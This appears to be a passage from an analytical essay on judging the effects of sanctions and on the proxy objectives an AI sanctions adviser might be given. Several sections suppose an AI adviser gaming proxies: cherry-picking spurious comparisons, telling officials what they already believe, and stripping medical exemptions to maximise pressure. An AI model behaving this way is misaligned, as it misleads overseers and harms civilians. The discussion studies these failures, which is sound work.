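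Neither side can read the effect of sanctions directly from these shares, because the oil price changed too. Rodríguez gives the example of a country whose income depends entirely on oil exports. The oil price halves, which halves the country's income. The price then recovers fully, but sanctions cut production by 75%, leaving income at a quarter of its original level. Income has halved twice, so its rate of decline is the same before and after the sanctions, even though they caused all of the second fall.

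The price of Venezuelan oil rose from $36 a barrel in 2017 to $79 in 2022. Anyone who thinks the economy would have recovered along with the price will attribute much more damage to the sanctions than someone who thinks the earlier decline would have continued. Rodríguez's *Scorched Earth Politics and Venezuela's Collapse* (2024) estimates that income per head would have fallen by 32% instead of 71% if the country had kept its access to world markets, which is a broader condition than the absence of sanctions.

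In *Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions*, Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) compared municipalities within Venezuela, so they didn't need to find a comparison country. Only 38 of Venezuela's 335 municipalities produce oil. If sanctions did their damage by disrupting the oil industry, those municipalities should have suffered more than the rest. The researchers compared night-time lights seen from satellites, sales of the cornflour used for arepas, migration to Colombia and voter turnout. Oil municipalities did not fare worse than the others after the sanctions on any of these measures, and by some estimates their lights dimmed slightly less.

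This design is better than comparing Venezuela with Colombia, because all the municipalities had the same government and inflation. But it can detect only differences between municipalities. Oil exports paid for imports and public spending throughout the country, so lost oil revenue could have hurt every municipality about equally, as Rodríguez argues. Morales-Arilla and colleagues accept that they would miss such a nationwide effect.

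An earlier study by Rodríguez compared oil ventures in the Orinoco Basin and found that those with access to foreign loans before the 2017 sanctions lost more output than those without. The two results are compatible because sanctions could have reduced oil production at particular firms while the resulting loss of income spread across the country. Neither design measures the size of that national loss, which is the subject of the dispute.

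### Why concessions are harder to explain

The methods that estimate a sanction's effect on GDP moderately well are much less useful for estimating its effect on concessions. Gutmann and colleagues contrast the clear economic harm they found with the limited evidence that sanctions change policy.

Synthetic control works by matching the target's past outcomes with those of a mix of other countries. GDP changes every year, so a researcher can look for countries whose economies moved like the target's. But a concession is usually a single event, and until it happens the target's record contains only refusals. Any mix of countries that had also refused would fit that record perfectly, so a good fit would be no evidence that the mix was a sensible comparison.

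There are also too few cases. Suppose 10% of targets would concede without sanctions and 20% would concede with them. Even if governments chose whom to sanction at random, researchers would need about 200 sanctioned and 200 unsanctioned disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest database, as noted earlier, has few cases of any one kind.

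Senders also tend to combine sanctions with diplomacy and force. Haiti's General Cédras, for example, gave up power under both an embargo and an imminent invasion. Economists can try to estimate how much income a country lost to sanctions and how much to war, but it is much less clear how to estimate how much an embargo, rather than the threat of invasion, contributed to a general's decision to resign.

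Long delays make it easy to give sanctions credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Governments fall, leaders die and wars end for many reasons. If each target had a 5% chance each year of dropping the disputed policy without any pressure, about 10% would have done so after two years and 40% after ten. Sanctions that had no effect but stayed in place for ten years could then appear to have a 40% success rate.

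### What the data allow without a comparison group

When there is no believable comparison group, researchers can still calculate bounds, the range of effects that the data allow. In the earlier 100-target example, 12 of the 60 sanctioned targets conceded, or 20%. The effect of the sanctions on this group is 20% minus the share that would have conceded without them, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

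| Targets that would have conceded without sanctions | Effect of the sanctions |
|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | +20 percentage points |
| 6 of 60 | +10 points |
| 12 of 60 | 0 |
| 30 of 60 | −30 points |
| 60 of 60 | −80 points |

The effect therefore lies between −80 and +20 percentage points. It is +20 if every concession happened because of the sanctions, and −80 if all 60 governments would have conceded without them and the sanctions caused 48 to refuse. More cases of the same kind would not narrow this range. If 1,200 of 6,000 sanctioned targets had conceded, it would still be −80 to +20, because we would still not know what the targets would have done without sanctions.

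Assuming that sanctions never prevent a concession narrows the range. Any target that would have conceded without sanctions then also conceded with them, so at most 12 of the 60 would have conceded anyway, and the effect lies between 0 and +20 percentage points. This removes four-fifths of the range without adding any data, so the conclusion that sanctions don't reduce the chance of a concession comes entirely from the assumption.

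Researchers can also narrow the range with evidence about individual cases. If the target governments' internal documents showed that at most six of those governments were considering a concession before the sanctions, the effect would be between +10 and +20 points. The lower limit would depend on how accurately historians had interpreted the documents.

The bounds also depend on how researchers code concessions. If strict coders accepted only six of the 12 and others accepted all of them, an adviser would have to start with bounds of −90 to +20 to cover both views.

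### When sanctions harden the target

The assumption that sanctions never make a concession less likely may be wrong. A leader who might have compromised quietly can look weak for giving in to foreign pressure, and some leaders gain support at home by defying it.

There is evidence that governments under sanctions sometimes become more militarised or more repressive. Gutmann and colleagues found that democracies under sanctions spent a larger share of their budgets on the military, and the increase peaked at 5.28 percentage points in the sixth year. Authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54% of the UN episodes discussed earlier. Djankov and Su found that human-rights sanctions correlate with worse protection of civil liberties, but senders choose these targets because of their abuses, so the correlation doesn't show that sanctions made protection worse.

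This evidence about concessions is indirect, because a government can buy more weapons and still sign an agreement. But where the demand is to stop repression, more repression is a direct move away from a concession. If sanctions caused more repression in even a few countries that would otherwise have eased up, the word "never" in the assumption is false.

The lower limit of zero could still hold if sanctions hardened a few governments, because it requires only that sanctions don't reduce the total number of concessions. If they hardened two governments and persuaded five others, the overall effect would still be positive. But defending the limit this way requires arguing that sanctions persuade more governments than they harden, which is close to assuming the answer.

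A more cautious approach is to estimate how many times sanctions could have backfired. Suppose experts think they hardened at most six of the 60 governments. In the worst case, those six and the 12 that conceded would all have conceded without sanctions. Sanctions would then have reduced the number of concessions from 18 to 12, so the lower limit is −10 percentage points and the range becomes −10 to +20. Officials who disagree about backfire can see how much their disagreement changes the range.

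### Predicting a concession and causing one

An AI adviser could become very good at predicting which sanctioned governments concede without learning whether sanctions help. If a model correctly predicted which 12 of the 60 targets would concede, the effect of the sanctions could still be anywhere from −80 to +20 percentage points. Its predictions would cover only what happened under sanctions, not what the governments would have done without them.

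The difference affects which targets the adviser recommends. Here are two invented governments:

| | Chance of conceding with sanctions | Chance without sanctions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A, facing an election it will probably lose | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| Government B, secure but short of money | 25% | 5% | +20 points |

An adviser that ranked targets by the predicted chance of a concession would choose A, where the opposition is likely to change the policy even without sanctions. Sanctions would have four times as much effect on B. A record of sanctioned governments contains only the first column, so a test on that record would reward the adviser for choosing A.

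An adviser should therefore report the range of possible effects and the assumption behind any narrower range. For the 60 targets, it could state that 20% conceded, that sanctions changed the concession rate by between −80 and +20 percentage points, and that the range narrows to between 0 and +20 only if sanctions did not reduce concessions overall. Officials given only the 20% figure would probably read it as the effect of the sanctions.

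Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. If officials think a sanction is worth imposing to win a concession only when it raises the chance of one by at least 25 percentage points, a maximum of 20 is enough to reject it, provided the new target resembles the old ones. If 5 points would be enough, the range leaves the decision open, and officials should know that their choice depends on their own judgement.

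### Whether better models could find the missing comparisons

A developer might reasonably object that stronger models could search the historical record for natural experiments, situations in which something close to chance decided who was sanctioned, as well as predict better. Researchers have found only a few such situations so far, and a model can read far more legislative records, court rulings and diplomatic archives than any research team. *Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* already describes a way to retrieve similar past cases from text and combine them into a comparison.

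Suppose a model found 30 disputes in which a sender meant to impose sanctions but a procedural accident stopped it, and three of the 30 targets conceded anyway. If these targets resembled the 60 that were sanctioned, the estimated effect would be the 20% concession rate with sanctions minus the 10% rate without them, or +10 points. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +25 points. That is still far narrower than −80 to +20, and it doesn't require assuming that sanctions never backfire.

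Accidents of this kind may be rare, and a more capable model can't find ones that never happened. The near misses researchers have used so far were not very accidental. One study that Rodríguez describes compared countries under UN sanctions with countries that escaped sanctions because a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed them. Growth slowed only in the sanctioned countries. But a permanent member that vetoes sanctions on a country may also keep trading with it, which would protect that country's economy with or without the veto. A model could find more vetoes, but each would raise the same problem.

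Natural experiments also measure whatever effect the accident happens to isolate, which may not be the one officials are asking about. The location of Venezuela's oil fields let researchers compare municipalities, but that comparison couldn't measure a national loss. Some questions do allow a proper experiment. Rodríguez suggests testing whether banks treat people or firms from a sanctioned country differently, much as researchers test for racial discrimination. An AI system could help run such a test on a large scale, although the test would measure access to banking and not the chance that sanctions win a concession.

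A large automated search can produce false findings by chance. If a model ran 1,000 comparisons and sanctions had no effect in any of them, about 50 would still look statistically significant at the 5% level. The model could then present the most convincing of the 50 with a plausible argument that chance had decided which targets were sanctioned. Officials can guard against this by requiring the developer to choose the comparison before the model has data on which targets conceded, and by asking how many other comparisons the model ran.

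## Proxy measures and what happens when a system maximises them

Economic damage is the obvious proxy for a developer to give an AI adviser. It is easier to estimate than a sanction's effect on policy, and it seems natural that greater damage will make a government give in sooner.

### Whether more pain brings compliance

In a 1967 article on the sanctions against Rhodesia, the sociologist Johan Galtung attacked what he called a naive theory: sanctions deprive people of things they value, the hardship turns them against their leaders, and the leaders comply. Galtung thought hardship could instead rally people to their government, at least at first, if they see the sanctions as an attack on the whole country, feel no sympathy for the sender and believe in their own cause. They also learn to smuggle, find substitutes and do without. He accepted that they might eventually turn against their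 leaders, but thought this could take a long time or never happen.

The best evidence against Galtung comes from *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013). Earlier studies had disagreed about whether costly sanctions work better, and most relied on a single statistical model. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors that other researchers had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in total. They used 842 cases from an earlier release of the TIES data, covering 1971 to 2000, and counted a case as a success if the target gave way or negotiated a settlement.

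Severe costs to the target were associated with success in every regression that included them. The association also held in separate analyses of 664 threats and 510 imposed sanctions. The involvement of an international institution was the only other reliable predictor at every stage. The sender's own costs were positively associated with success in some models and negatively in others, depending on which other factors were included.

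This makes it hard to argue that pain usually backfires, but it doesn't make damage a good objective. Bapat and colleagues recorded only whether the target's costs were "severe or major". A model trained on that variable could learn that heavy costs go with success more often than light ones, but not whether a 9% loss of GDP is better than a 5% loss. The researchers also say they were looking for reliable correlations, not testing causes. Nooruddin's correction for selection cut the estimated effect of costs by about half.

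### Six measures an adviser could maximise

Damage is only one of the proxies a developer might choose.

| Measure | What it tracks | What happens when a system maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage | Income the target's economy loses | The adviser prefers broad measures, even if they mostly hurt people with no influence |
| Number of designations | People, firms and ships the sender has listed | The adviser lists whatever is easiest to list, such as small front companies |
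| Trade blocked | The fall in recorded trade | Goods travel through third countries, and large shipments of unimportant goods outscore small ones of vital parts |
| Target revenue | Money reaching the target's government | The adviser cuts exports so far that their price rises, or ignores the effect on other buyers |
| Announced concessions | What the target has promised | The adviser seeks promises that the target won't keep, or would have made anyway |
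| Officials' approval | Whether the people who asked like the advice | The adviser tells officials what they already believe |

Designations are the easiest measure to count and probably the worst guide to results. According to GAO, the State and Treasury departments had listed more than 6,000 people and organisations under Russia-related authorities by January 2025. That figure measures the departments' work, not its effect on Russia. If a smuggler uses 30 shell companies instead of one, OFAC can add 30 names to its list without stopping any more trade.

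Revenue is a better measure when the goal is to limit what a government can spend, but it depends on prices as well as volumes. If sanctions cut a country's oil exports by 10% and the shortage raises the world price by 15%, the country's oil revenue rises by 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). An adviser that assumed a fixed price would count this as a 10% loss.

Announced concessions are the closest proxy for what most senders want, but a target can announce a concession long before carrying it out. General Cédras signed an agreement to let Haiti's elected president return, but the president got back only after an invasion force had set out, 15 months later. An AI adviser rewarded at the signing would have received the same reward whether or not the president returned.

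Officials usually have to rate a recommendation long before anyone knows how it turned out, so their approval reflects how convincing it sounds. A system trained on their ratings would learn to write convincing memos, which is useful only if the recommendations are also right. Approval has this problem even though it keeps people in charge, which may make it look safer than the other measures.

### Four ways a correlation breaks down

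Even if severe costs have correlated with success in past sanctions, an adviser that maximises costs can still give bad advice. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy can fail when a system optimises for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens because every measure contains some error, and the option with the highest score tends to have a large error in its favour. Suppose an adviser forecasts the damage from 20 sanctions packages, each of which would cost the target 3% of GDP. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest of the 20 forecasts will be about 4.9% on average. Officials will choose that package expecting nearly 5% and get 3%. This gap grows as the adviser compares more packages.

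An extremal failure occurs when a system pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed the correlation. Moderate hardship might lead a cabinet to compromise, while extreme hardship might leave no cabinet able to carry out a deal. A government that can no longer pay its soldiers, for example, may be unable to make them hand over their weapons. Past sanctions would give little warning of this if few had caused that much damage.

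In a causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated because something else affects both. A determined sender may impose severe sanctions and also move troops to the border, and the target may give in because of the troops. The 18 factors that Bapat and colleagues tested don't include military force. An adviser that treats the correlation between severe sanctions and concessions as causal would recommend severe sanctions alone.

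Adversarial failure happens only when someone with different aims responds to the measure. If a sender judges its export controls by recorded shipments of microchips, the target's suppliers can label the chips as something else, so recorded shipments fall while the chips keep arriving.

More data would make the damage forecasts more accurate and might reveal what happens at higher levels of hardship. But it would not by itself separate the effect of sanctions from that of troops, and suppliers hiding their shipments will try to make the new data misleading too.

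### Three packages with three different winners

Here are three invented sanctions packages. Higher civilian harm scores are worse, and the last column is the percentage chance of a concession minus the harm score.

| Package | GDP loss | Chance of a concession | Civilian harm | Concession points minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15% | 2 | 13 |
| B | 5% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| C | 9% | 12% | 30 | −18 |

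An adviser that maximises damage picks C, one that maximises the chance of a concession picks B, and one that also counts civilian harm picks A. All three have the same accurate forecasts and differ only in their objective.

C is a clear case of proxy misspecification, in which the proxy differs from the goal in a way that makes the system's highest-scoring recommendation a bad one. It has the lowest chance of a concession and does the most harm. Damage would look like a sound proxy to anyone who had only seen packages like A and B, where three more points of damage come with a five-point higher chance of a concession. Extrapolating from those packages would give C a 27% chance of a concession, more than twice the true figure.

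The choice between A and B depends on how officials value harm. Compared with A, B adds five concession points and eight harm points, so A is better if officials think avoiding one point of harm is worth more than 5/8 of a concession point. Officials can disagree about this, just as they can about how to weight the purposes of a sanction. Nobody who dislikes civilian harm even slightly has a reason to choose C.

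The table also leaves out the option of doing nothing, which causes no harm from sanctions and might still be followed by a concession. If the target has a 14% chance of conceding without sanctions, doing nothing scores 14, which is higher than A's score. An adviser that scored doing nothing as zero would recommend A, although A would raise the chance of a concession by only one percentage point and cause two points of harm.

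### Deaths in sanctioned countries

Real civilian harm is much harder to measure. The most prominent recent attempt, *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025, *The Lancet Global Health*), compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, with and without sanctions by the US, the EU or the UN. Its models control for fixed differences between countries, worldwide changes such as better medicine, and national conditions including income, schooling, democracy and war. They also give more weight to unsanctioned cases that resemble the sanctioned ones.

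Sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by about 8.8% and that of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2.4%. Unilateral sanctions, those the US or EU imposed without a parallel UN programme, caused an estimated 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). That is 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and more than five times the average annual number of battle deaths.

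Rodríguez and colleagues looked at death rates before and after sanctions began, to check that the sanctions came before the harm. They found no clear difference beforehand. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years, 9% higher in the next three and 11% higher after that. An adviser judged on a sanction's first year would miss most of this harm.

They also used countries' voting records in the UN General Assembly, since the US and EU are less likely to sanction governments that vote as they do. This test works only if a country's voting record affects its death rates through sanctions alone. That is doubtful, because a government that opposes the US may also receive less aid or investment.

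None of the mortality study's 14 estimates for UN sanctions showed a statistically significant effect. But earlier research by Gutmann's team found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than US ones did, as Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter that otherwise supports the study. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of research on poorer countries, also reports sizeable harm from both UN and US sanctions. An adviser that took its harm scores from the mortality study alone might treat UN sanctions as harmless.

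Iran's case also complicates the use of life expectancy as a proxy for harm from sanctions. The country has been under some of the longest and broadest sanctions in the world, but in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) sees no clear break in its life expectancy when sanctions changed. A 20-year study of 28 Iranian health indicators did find recurring problems with the supply and cost of medicine and with patients' ability to continue treatment. Majdzadeh thinks the health system and families may have absorbed or delayed the harm, and wants monitors to watch for medicine shortages, procurement delays and interrupted treatment.

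This correction is useful to anyone designing an adviser, though Majdzadeh has an interest in it, having been commissioned by the World Health Organization to develop such a monitoring tool. The mortality study estimates an average, so one country without a visible break doesn't refute it. But the average would be a poor forecast for Iran. It would also be a poor warning system anywhere, because deaths appear in the statistics after people have already gone without care.

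### Costs to the countries that impose sanctions

GDP can also fail to reflect the economic harm sanctions do to the countries that impose them. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) used data on 129 countries to estimate how prices and incomes would have changed in 42 countries had they not joined the sanctions on Russia. Compared with 2019 to 2021, consumer prices in those 42 countries rose about 7.5% more between 2022 and 2024 than the model predicted without sanctions, but the paper found no reliable loss of GDP per head.

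The 7.5% figure is the change in the gap between actual and predicted prices since the earlier period. In 2022 to 2024, prices were about 2% above the predicted path, which implies that they were about 5% below it before the invasion. A developer who entered 7.5% as the gap itself would overstate the cost.

Sanctions also did not cause the whole rise. Rios and colleagues say their estimate includes the effects of Russia's own cuts in energy supplies, the search for new suppliers and government support for households. Countries that had relied more on Russian energy saw larger price rises and slower growth. An adviser that counted only the sender's GDP would report that the sanctions cost almost nothing, and officials would be unprepared when voters complained about heating bills.

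### What happens to costs that nobody lists

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) shows why an adviser can't be relied on to leave unlisted costs roughly where they are. The paper models a world with several features that people value, and a system whose objective includes only some of them. The system keeps making changes that raise its score, but resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another.

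Their theorem states that if this process settles, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unlisted feature were still above that value, the system could give up a little more of it to improve a listed one, so the process would not have settled. Under further conditions, the loss to people has no limit, however good the score becomes.

A system that advises on sanctions might be set to maximise pressure on the target's government, with an objective that omits civilians' access to medicine, prices at home and the patience of allies. Every exemption for medicine lets some money or goods through, so the system has a reason to recommend removing the exemptions one after another, even if nobody designed it to be hostile to patients.

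The theorem assumes that the system can keep trading one feature for another until there is nothing left to gain. An adviser choosing among A, B and C can't do that, since the worst it can recommend is C. A system that designs its own packages has far more options, and it might reach C early in its search and go on to worse packages. People's welfare can also improve at first, while the system is making easy gains, so a short trial might look encouraging.

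Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. Developers can require the system to keep the features its objective leaves out close to their current levels, or people can revise the objective as the system works. Both are hard to apply to sanctions, because developers have to know which features to hold steady, and officials can revise an objective only after they notice the harm, which may take years if they are waiting for mortality data.

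### How Russia adapted to the oil price cap

The oil price cap was meant to reduce Russia's revenue and keep energy markets stable, but these goals conflicted. Treasury officials thought that stopping Russian oil altogether would raise prices everywhere, so the coalition behind the cap (the G7, the EU and Australia) let its companies keep shipping and insuring oil that sold for $60 a barrel or less.

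Russia responded by moving more of its oil on a "shadow fleet" of tankers that did not depend on those companies. GAO concluded that the cap had probably helped keep Russian production and exports fairly stable, but that the shadow fleet had made the cap less effective.

An adviser that tracks compliance with a price cap could miss a recovery in Russia's oil revenue. In an invented example, Russia sells 100 barrels at $75 each, for $7,500. A $60 cap then takes effect. At first every barrel needs a ship or insurer from the coalition, so revenue falls to $6,000. Later, 60 barrels move to the shadow fleet and sell for $70 each, while the other 40 sell at the cap, and revenue recovers to $6,600. If the adviser's proxy is the share of coalition-serviced oil that sells within the cap, it stays at 100%.

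Lowering the cap to $45 a barrel could raise Russia's revenue, because it gives Russia more reason to avoid coalition ships. If 90 barrels now travel on the shadow fleet and sell at $70, and only 10 sell at $45, revenue is $6,750, which is more than under the $60 cap. An adviser trained on the first month would instead forecast a further fall, to $4,500.

Russia's gain in this example is smaller than it looks, because old tankers and alternative insurance cost money. If the purpose is to make the war more expensive, those costs are a partial success. The adviser would need to measure Russia's revenue after subtracting them, which is harder than checking invoices.

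The shadow fleet also helped with the coalition's other goal by keeping Russian oil on the market. An adviser told only to minimise Russia's revenue would recommend sanctioning every tanker in it. If that worked, the oil would stop flowing and the world price would rise, which the cap was supposed to prevent. If it only partly worked, the higher price might make up for the barrels Russia couldn't sell.

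### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The US launched Operation Economic Outcast, a sanctions campaign against Iran and its trading partners, on August 24, 2026. Its goals and the figures used to report on it show what an AI system designing such a campaign might be asked to maximise, though no public evidence suggests that an AI system designed this one.

Officials gave several aims. One was to collapse the regime, as quoted in the headline of Bull (2026), *'We are going to collapse this regime'*. The State Department wanted to restrict the revenue Iran uses for attacks and repression, according to a fact sheet in a sanctions blog post, Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet* (2026). In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to "economically asphyxiate" Iran until it agreed to a peace deal, as Benari (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

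The aims of bringing down a government and reaching a deal with it can conflict. A government that expects the pressure to continue until it falls has little reason to sign a deal, much as Saddam Hussein had little reason to disarm. An adviser that maximised damage would not distinguish between the two aims, because it would count more damage as progress towards both.

Bessent also wanted to cut off every remaining economic lifeline to Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Bessent vows ‘economic D-Day’ against Iran* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a commentary the blogger produced with the AI model Claude, calls this a "zero leakage" approach. Leakage is a tempting proxy because it has an obvious target of zero, but the last few transactions are likely to include some the sender never meant to stop, such as purchases of medicine.

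Much of the public reporting was about designations. On the first day the Treasury listed nearly 60 people, organisations and ships. It also opened five more sectors of Iran's economy to sanctions, including gold and shipping. According to Mr. Sanctions, it listed nobody under those new powers that day. A later release, U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*, announced the designation of more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key personnel.

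A simple count would give each of these the same weight as VTB, the large Russian bank named in the US Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*. The US had already imposed blocking sanctions on VTB in February 2022, so even that listing may have added less than it seems to.

The count of designations also leaves out the decisions that matter most. China buys roughly 90% of Iran's exported oil, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging*, calls this trade the real test of the campaign. Bessent named no countries or deadlines at the launch. The US already had strong secondary sanctions but enforced them selectively. An adviser rewarded for designations could recommend listing hundreds of small traders and never suggest confronting a major Chinese bank.

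Leakage figures can also reflect causes other than sanctions. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* reports that Iran has "no oil on the water" beyond the American military blockade. But Ravid's *Bessent unveils sanctions designed to cripple Iran* (2026) reports that the blockade had already stopped most of Iran's oil exports before the operation began. A model trained on the oil figures could easily attribute the blockade's effect to the new sanctions.

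Iran's economy did suffer. The rial had fallen to a record low of 2 million to the dollar on the day of the launch, and in October Bessent described the economy as "collapsing" (Bennett, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Iran's economy is 'collapsing' as Treasury tightens financial vise*). But Ravid points out that years of earlier sanctions had not significantly changed Iran's regional behaviour or its position on its nuclear programme.

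There were also signs that the pain mattered to Iran's leaders. Shortly before the launch, President Masoud Pezeshkian argued for ending the war while Iran was in a strong position. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and chief negotiator, warned that military power would not save a country whose people were hungry. These statements are better evidence about a possible concession than the exchange rate, because they come from people who could help make one. But they came after months of war and blockade, so they can't show what the sanctions contributed.

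On September 10 the campaign also changed how OFAC handles requests for special permission to deal with Iran. Under OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), staff now presume denial, with exceptions where the law requires them or in circumstances such as a risk to life. An adviser scored on leakage would count every refusal as a gain. The exception for risk to life works as a hard limit, but it may not help a patient whose treatment becomes slower or more expensive without an obvious emergency. Majdzadeh's measures of shortages and interrupted care could detect that harm if someone collects the data and includes it in the adviser's objective.

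## A system that searches for designs of economic pressure

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs economic pressure by maximising a proxy. Researchers at the University of Southern California built it with funding from the US Army Research Office, and have so far used it only against a simulated country.

The paper models indirect pressure, in which the sender changes the incentives of the target's citizens, firms and institutions so that they push their own government towards the policy the sender wants. It gives two invented examples. In one, the sender offers the target's citizens a guaranteed right to immigrate for a limited time, which can put pressure on the government even if few people leave. In the other, the sender offers the target's banks credit that gets cheaper as the country's regulations move towards what the sender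 wants.

### From six choices to a written policy

Each design consists of six choices: when the influence operates, which part of society it presses on, how the pressure spreads, how long it lasts without more spending, how easily the target's government can trace it, and who bears the cost. One choice has four options and the other five have three each, which gives 4 × 3⁵ = 972 designs.

A program simulates every design for 30 periods. In each period *t*, the target's compliance *y*ₜ lies between 0 (full resistance) and 1 (full compliance). Pressure affects the target's policy through three channels: its government, its population and its private sector. The longer the pressure goes on, the more likely the government is to work out who is behind it, and a design can delay this discovery but not prevent it. Once the government finds out, the government channel starts to work against the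 sender, and the target's capacity to resist doubles.

The optimiser looks for the design with the most compliance in total:

maximise *y*₀ + *y*₁ + … + *y*₃₀, while total spending stays within the budget.

In the published test, the sender spends the same amount in every period and always uses the whole budget, so the designs differ only in their six choices. Language models can then write up a design as a concrete policy.

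The objective adds up compliance over time, so a small, lasting shift can score higher than a brief full concession. A target that stays at 0.1 for 30 periods contributes 3 points, while one that complies fully for only two periods contributes 2.

In the test, no design raised compliance above about 0.29, well short of the 0.5 threshold the researchers had set for measuring how quickly a design works. Gurney and colleagues attribute the low values to their provisional settings and make claims only about the ranking. But all 972 designs would presumably count as failures in most of the datasets described earlier, and the optimiser still selected a best one. It could not have recommended doing nothing, because that was not among the options.

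### Why the target pays in the top designs

All the top-ranked designs put the cost on the target and used pressure that persists after the sender stops spending. In their discussion of ethics, Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that the model rewards designs that are deniable and that shift costs onto the target's population and firms.

The system favors designs that make the target pay because its model assumes that pressure works mainly through the government when the sender bears the cost, and more through the population and firms when the target does. Only the government channel reverses after detection, so a design that relies less on it loses less when detected.

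Suppose each channel carries 1 unit of pressure in the sender's favour, and the government channel changes to −1 after detection. The weights below are invented.

| | Sender pays | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the government | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on the population | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight on firms | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Net pressure before detection | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Net pressure after detection | −0.2 | 0.6 |

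The two designs work equally well until the government notices, after which only the one that makes the target pay still works. The calculation doesn't subtract what the target's people lose. Of the three options for who pays, the search chose the one that is worst for those people, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about harms left out of an objective would lead us to expect.

Deniability has a similar advantage, because a design that is harder to trace provokes less resistance at first and takes longer to detect. In the model, the sender's credibility is a fixed number, unaffected by how openly the sender acts, so there is no reason to act openly. Real senders often have a reason, since a government can't give in to a demand it has never received. Designs in the top group were not consistently deniable, probably because detection matters less once the target is paying.

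Gurney and colleagues call the pattern a check that their program matches their equations, not a finding about the world. They chose the model's numbers by qualitative reasoning, without estimating any from past cases. They also reran the search 100 times with altered numbers, but always kept the assumed order, so that a "high" setting stayed above a "medium" one. The reruns test whether the exact sizes matter, but they can't show whether economic hardship would turn the target's people against the sender.

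There is some evidence that sanctions can increase support for the government they target. Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi (2024), in *To Russia with Love?*, compared Russian districts by how much export trade their regions had lost to the 2014 sanctions. They estimate that exposure to sanctions raised the vote share of Putin and his party by 13% in the average district. The gains came mostly from the Communists, and the liberal opposition's share hardly changed, which suggests that nationalist voters moved towards the government.

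*Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* points partly the other way. In two surveys in Russia, telling people about sanctions did not make them rally to the government, and some groups supported it less. But the information also lowered support for the countries imposing the sanctions. Open sanctions differ from the indirect pressure in the model, but both studies cast doubt on whether pressure through the public still helps the sender after the government has identified the source.

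If the population channel in the invented example also reversed after detection, but only when the target pays, net pressure in the right-hand column would fall from 0.6 to −0.2. That is the same as when the sender pays, so shifting the cost to the target would no longer have an advantage.

### What calibration would require

Gurney and colleagues want to replace their illustrative numbers with estimates from experts and historical cases. Those estimates would have the selection problems described earlier, and another that is specific to deniable pressure. Measures that nobody traced to their sender are missing from the historical record, so estimates of how quickly governments detect deniable measures would come from the ones that were caught. This would probably make detection look faster than it is.

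The model also suits some targets much better than others. It depends on firms, civil society and government factions that can act independently, and its authors accept that many autocracies lack them. This rules out using the model, or weakens the case for using it, against several of the governments that the US sanctions most heavily.

It also has only two countries. In *Bystander on the Fence*, Morgan and Xia (2026) model sanctions on Russian oil, treating India and China as one player that can side with either party or act alone. The version in which India and China cooperated with Russia best fitted the observed trade. The sanctions could have been roughly 70% more effective if the two countries had acted alone or if the sanctioning coalition had made them a better offer. A search that leaves out third countries might produce a ranking of designs that would change once one of those countries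 intervened.

### Putting a price on the harm

One possible fix is to subtract a penalty for harm from each design's score. The paper's two examples, which the researchers specified by hand to illustrate the model, show how this would work. Neither example came near the top of the ranking.

| | Immigration offer | Bank credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Target | Shared |
| Total compliance | 0.941 | 0.325 |
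| Period by which detection is more likely than not | 13 | 15 |
| Share of peak compliance left at the end if spending stops halfway | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Rank out of 972 | 287 | 638 |

The immigration offer leads by 0.941 − 0.325 = 0.616. If *h* is the harm a design does and *p* is the penalty per unit of harm, the revised score is total compliance minus *p* × *h*. The immigration offer falls behind when *p* times its extra harm exceeds 0.616. An extra penalty of 0.5 leaves it ahead, at 0.441 to 0.325, while an extra penalty of 0.7 puts it behind, at 0.241 to 0.325.

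On the model's scale, 1 is one period of full compliance, so if we took a period to be a month, 0.616 would be about 18 days. Officials would have to decide whether that much compliance was worth the extra harm to the target's people. They could not settle this from the paper's data, because the simulation records who is harmed but not how much or in what way. Even with perfect calibration, they could not use the model to determine how much they ought to care about that harm.

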